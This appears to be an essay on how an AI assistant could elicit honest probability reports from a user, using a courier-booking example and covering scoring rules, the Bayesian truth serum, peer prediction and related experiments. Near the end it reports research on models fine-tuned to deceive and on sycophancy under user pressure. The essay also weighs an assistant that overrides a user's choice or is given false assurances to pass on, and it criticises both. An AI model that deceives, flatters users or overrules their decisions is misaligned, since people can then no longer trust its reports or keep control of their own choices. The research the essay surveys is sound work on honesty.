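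The promise is hard to believe because breaking it would look like good service: once she has said 0.6, the assistant estimates that the courier is worth $6 to her and that canceling it would save her $24. A developer could make the promise more credible by keeping her answer away from the part of the system that makes bookings. The developer could also show her what the assistant has inferred, including the $50, let her delete it, and agree to compensate her if the assistant ever cancels a courier she asked for. She can see whether today's courier comes, but she would need an outside auditor to find out whether her answer went into training.

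Even if she believes the promise, it may not work at once, because shading her answers may have become a habit. Strictness became a habit in the same way for people who trained an AI in the ultimatum game. The promise also gives her no reason to think carefully, and careful thought seemed to matter in the inflation survey.

### Asking what the courier is worth to her

The assistant could ask about money instead of probability. *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* recommends finding the dollar value of a good with a price list that has the good in one column and rising amounts of money in the other. Each row would give the user a choice between courier delivery for this parcel and a sum of money, and the assistant would carry out her choice from one row picked at random. If her belief were 0.6, she would switch to the money at $48.

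As Pęski and Stewart showed, a reward for this answer needn't distort her choice. The assistant can use the answer to buy her a courier whenever the price is below $48, but $48 is again only her belief multiplied by her loss.

To separate the two, the assistant could also ask what she would pay to remove a known 12% risk of lateness. If she says $9.60, her loss from lateness is $80, and her belief about the post must be $48 ÷ $80, or 0.6. The question has to state the risk as a given. If the assistant instead showed her the delivery records and asked again what the courier was worth, her belief might move only halfway from 0.6 to 0.12, reaching 0.36, and she would say $28.80. An assistant that thought she had fully accepted the 12% would then infer a loss of $240 and an original belief of 0.2.

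This method has two main weaknesses. The second question is hard to turn into a real offer, because the assistant would have to sell her protection against a risk of exactly 12%. And if the assistant will use her answers to overrule her, she has a reason to distort them. By claiming that she would pay $30 to remove the 12% risk, she could make her loss look like $250 and keep the courier.

### Telling her that honesty serves her best

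In the Pittsburgh urn experiment, people answered more honestly when the researchers left out the numbers and told them that accuracy gave them the best chance of winning. An assistant could likewise tell a user that an honest answer serves her best. But as Pęski and Stewart point out, a researcher can honestly say this only if the incentives make it true.

Under the assistant's original rule, the assurance that honesty is best for her would be false. If she honestly answers 0.6, she doesn't get a courier that she expects would leave her $18 better off. Even if the assistant thinks she is better off without the courier, honesty has to be best given what *she* believes, and she will feel misled when the courier doesn't come. For a user who would lose $300, the assurance is false even by the assistant's own figures, since answering 0.6 honestly loses her a courier worth $36.

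The assurance is true if she makes the decision herself, if a promise protects her choice, or if the assistant uses her probability throughout. In those cases it has no downside and may help users who have guessed wrongly how the assistant works, such as those who exaggerate because they think it will protect their courier. A narrower statement, such as "Your answer won't change how this parcel travels," would be better because she can check it. However, a false assurance may work just as well until users discover the truth, so a developer may be tempted to give the assurance whether or not it is true.

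### Paying for accuracy

A payment for accuracy suits questions where everyone will see the outcome and the user has little stake in it, such as whether a flight will land on time or a meeting will overrun. For her own parcel, a quadratic payment would have to exceed about $78 to deter the false answer of 0.12, unless the assistant already knew her loss and could charge her for her influence. An assistant that doesn't want to pay could show her how often the things she called 70% likely happened. That would help her improve, but it would give her little reason to be honest when she wants something other than accuracy.

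Predictions about schedules have a further problem, because the user often controls the outcome. A user paid to predict whether she will finish a report by Friday can give a probability of 0 and then not finish it, like the student who picks an answer she knows is wrong.

The assistant must also be careful about acting on answers it has paid for. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) proves that when there are more than two outcomes, risk aversion can put a person's reports in the wrong order. Under one common model of risk aversion, with a logarithmic payment, her best report for each outcome is proportional to the square root of her belief. Suppose a parcel arriving a day late costs her $10 and a lost parcel $500.

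| | On time | A day late | Lost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief about office A | 48% | 48% | 4% | $24.80 |
| Her report about office A | 43.7% | 43.7% | 12.6% | about $67 |
| Her belief about office B | 96% | 0% | 4% | $20.00 |
| Her report about office B | 83.0% | 0% | 17.0% | about $85 |

She thinks office B is better, but an assistant that took her reports literally would send her parcel from office A. This can't happen with only two outcomes, because a higher belief then always leads to a higher report. Paying in chances of a prize would also remove this source of error.

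### Reading answers as evidence

The assistant could accept that some answers will be false and compare users' answers with what they do. Suppose the user who paid $30 for a courier says the chance of late post was 0.1. That would mean lateness would cost her at least $300. But last month she turned down a $10 guarantee of on-time delivery for a similar parcel, on a service with an advertised 12% chance of lateness. If she believed the advertisement, lateness costs her less than about $83, and she would have paid for the courier only if she thought the chance of late post was at least 0.36. Either her answer is false or something else differed, such as what was in the parcel.

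With many users, the assistant could also estimate how much people usually shade their answers and correct for it. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller propose such a correction for answers that are rewarded with payments. If a researcher knows how attitudes to risk vary in a population, the method can recover the group's average belief from shaded answers, but not any one person's belief.

Users may adapt to a correction, however. If the assistant doubles every stated probability because it expects people to halve them, a user who discovers this can say a quarter of what she believes. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyze what a decision maker should do about this. In their model, a person's answer is

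x = η + m × β × γ

where η is the answer she would give if nothing depended on it, β is how strongly the decision follows her answer, γ is how readily she shades, and m is how easy shading is for everyone. The decision maker wants the decision to match η. If everyone shaded by the same amount, it could just subtract that amount. It loses information because some people shade more than others, and it can't tell a high η from a high γ.

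In their illustration, a naive decision maker starts by following answers fully, with a weight of 1. People respond by shading their answers, the decision maker re-estimates the weight, and this repeats until the weight settles at 0.7. Frankel and Kartik prove that the decision maker should instead commit to a lower weight, such as 0.6, because people then shade less and their answers become more informative. In a simple version of the model that fits these figures, if ignoring the answers gives an average squared error of 1, following them fully gives 0.87, re-estimating until the weight settles gives 0.30, and committing to 0.6 gives 0.27. Most of the improvement in this example therefore comes from re-estimation.

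The lower weight is also hard to maintain. When the decision maker uses a weight of 0.6, the answers it receives would justify about 0.75, so it is always tempted to rely on them more. Frankel and Kartik add that in a competitive market, a bank that deliberately underuses credit data would be at a disadvantage. Developers competing to offer the most responsive assistant might face the same pressure.

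A developer could also choose how much of the rule to reveal. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that revealing part of a rule can make decisions more accurate, if it tells qualified people enough to pass without telling unqualified people enough to cheat. But in that model, changing how you look to the system takes effort or money, while the courier user can just type a different number.

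*Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) applies the cheap-talk model to users who report data to a learning system. With one quantity and every value equally likely, the two sides can disagree only as much as in the standard model before no information gets through. With several quantities and a suitably symmetric spread of possibilities, some information always gets through, however large the conflict. The user can honestly reveal whether she is above or below average on a combination of the quantities that the two sides don't disagree about. The courier user might therefore have no reason to lie about when she will be home, even if the assistant can't trust what she says about the post. An assistant would do well to ask such questions first and rely most on their answers.

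### When nobody can ever check the answer

The assistant most wants to know what the user believed when she bought the courier, and no delivery record can confirm that. Drazen Prelec proposed a method for such questions in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how everyone else will answer. The method then rewards answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted:

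score = log(actual share giving that answer ÷ average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, and people also earn a separate score for accurate predictions.

Suppose the assistant asks many courier users, "When you paid, did you think the post would probably be late?" Everyone starts out thinking that the true share of "yes" is equally likely to be 60% or 20%. A user whose own honest answer is "yes" treats it as evidence that others feel the same, so Bayes' rule raises her probability for the 60% case to 0.75. She predicts that 50% of people will say "yes". A user whose honest answer is "no" gives the 60% case a probability of one third and predicts 33%. If everyone answers and predicts honestly, the scores are:

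| Answer | Score if 60% say yes | Score if 20% say yes | Average expected by an honest "yes" | Average expected by an honest "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Each user expects the honest answer to score higher, because people who hold a view think it is more common than others do, so they expect the group to underestimate how common it is.

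In "peer prediction", which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published in 2005, users give their own answers but don't predict other people's. The assistant turns each answer into a forecast of what one other randomly chosen person will say, then scores the forecast against that person's answer. In this example, it would treat "yes" as a 50% forecast that the other person says "yes", and "no" as a 33% forecast. Under the $10 quadratic rule, a false answer costs the user 28 cents on average. To make these forecasts, the assistant must know the users' shared starting beliefs, which the truth serum doesn't require.

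*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out two weaknesses of peer prediction. The method gives a person no incentive to report their view unless that view is informative about other people's. It also has equilibria in which answers carry no information and people earn at least as much as they would by being honest. In the example, someone who honestly answers "yes" expects to earn $7.50, and someone who honestly answers "no" expects to earn $7.78. But if everyone agrees to say "no", each person earns $8.89, and anyone who switches to "yes" earns only $7.50.

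Both methods also assume that people care only about the score. If saying "yes" loses the courier user a delivery worth $18 to her, the truth serum would have to pay about $59 per point to keep her honest, and peer prediction would need a full payment of about $648. The truth serum's proof also assumes a large group whose members share the same starting beliefs.

### Tests of the truth serum on people

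In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognized. A third of the items were fake, so claiming to recognize them showed carelessness or dishonesty. Participants in the truth-serum groups heard that the method rewards honesty and that the top third of scorers would win $25.

| | Fake items "recognized" without the truth serum | With it |
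|---|---|---|
| No payment for claiming | 20% | 14% |
| 10 cents for every item claimed | 42% | 14% |

The second row is closest to the courier user's position because people could gain by lying, but Weaver and Prelec made honesty pay more. Someone who claimed every item would have gained about $4.17, while a one-in-three chance of $25 is worth $8.33.

Some of the effect may have come from telling people that the method worked. In another of their experiments, 27 people saw what each answer earned but got no explanation and no request to be honest. They claimed fewer fake items as the survey went on, so the payments seem to matter too.

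In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues paid thousands of people a cent for every coin flip they reported as heads. Honest reports would be about 50% tails. People reported 43% tails by default, and 47% when told that an algorithm, Bayesian truth serum, would score their honesty and that the top third would get a bonus. In a similar experiment with dice, also showing people their scores live did not make their reports significantly more honest than the announcement alone.

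Two later preregistered studies were less encouraging. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen asked people for their opinions on topics such as torture and moral responsibility. They did not replicate an earlier finding that the method changes people's answers, although they could have missed a small effect. They also found weak evidence that predicting other people's answers changes one's own, so an assistant that used the method might alter the belief it was trying to measure.

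Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people whether they agreed with statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." With the truth serum, agreement fell from 25.0 to about 23.0 on a scale from 10 to 50, although the researchers had expected it to make people admit to more unpopular views. Paying part of the bonus halfway through, to build trust, made no difference. People may have tried to please the researchers, or they may have thought harder and honestly disagreed. The study can't show which, because nobody knew the participants' real views.

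The clearest successes therefore come from questions where researchers could recognize false answers, at least on average, and where each lie was small and earned a few cents. Asking a user what she used to believe about the post is more like asking the opinion questions, and she may have much more to gain by lying.

### Truth serums for language models

Researchers have recently used these methods to train language models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer, so no one has to know the right answer. They used this score to train an 8-billion-parameter model that had been fine-tuned to deceive, and it recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even when the predicting model had only 135 million parameters. They also prove that a large and varied pool of models can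 make honesty approximately optimal even if starting beliefs differ.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use the truth serum to stop a model from giving in to users. The model answers the same true-or-false question many times while the user presses a view, and each time it also predicts what its other answers will be. Training rewards answers that turn out more common than predicted. Under pressure, the model changed its answer 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%. A simpler method that gives rare answers a larger reward also worked, but two versions of the truth serum with better guarantees for small groups did not. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the extra reward for rarer answers matters more than the proof that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward.

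Sampling one model many times provides a large group and shared starting beliefs, both of which are hard to get from people. The model also has no parcel at stake. These results therefore don't show that a truth serum would make the courier user honest. They may still help the assistant state its disagreement, because a model trained this way should be more likely to keep reporting 12% when she insists on 0.6.

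### What each design requires

| Design | Observable outcome | Money or its equivalent | Known user values | Many users | Trust in the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the disagreement and let her decide | No, but it needs a reliable figure | No | No | No | Yes, in its figure |
| Promise not to use the answer against her | No | No, though a penalty for breaking it helps | No | No | Yes, including about later uses |
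| Ask what the courier is worth to her | No | Yes, for a real price list | No | No | Yes, if she fears being overruled |
| Say that honesty serves her best | No | No | No, if she keeps the decision | No | Yes |
| Pay for accuracy | Yes | Yes | Only if she has a stake in the answer | No | Yes, that it will pay |
| Treat answers as evidence | No, but it helps | No | Roughly | Yes, to estimate typical shading | Only for a promise to rely on answers less |
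| Bayesian truth serum or peer prediction | No | Yes | No, if she has no stake in the answer | Yes | Yes, that the scoring rewards honesty |
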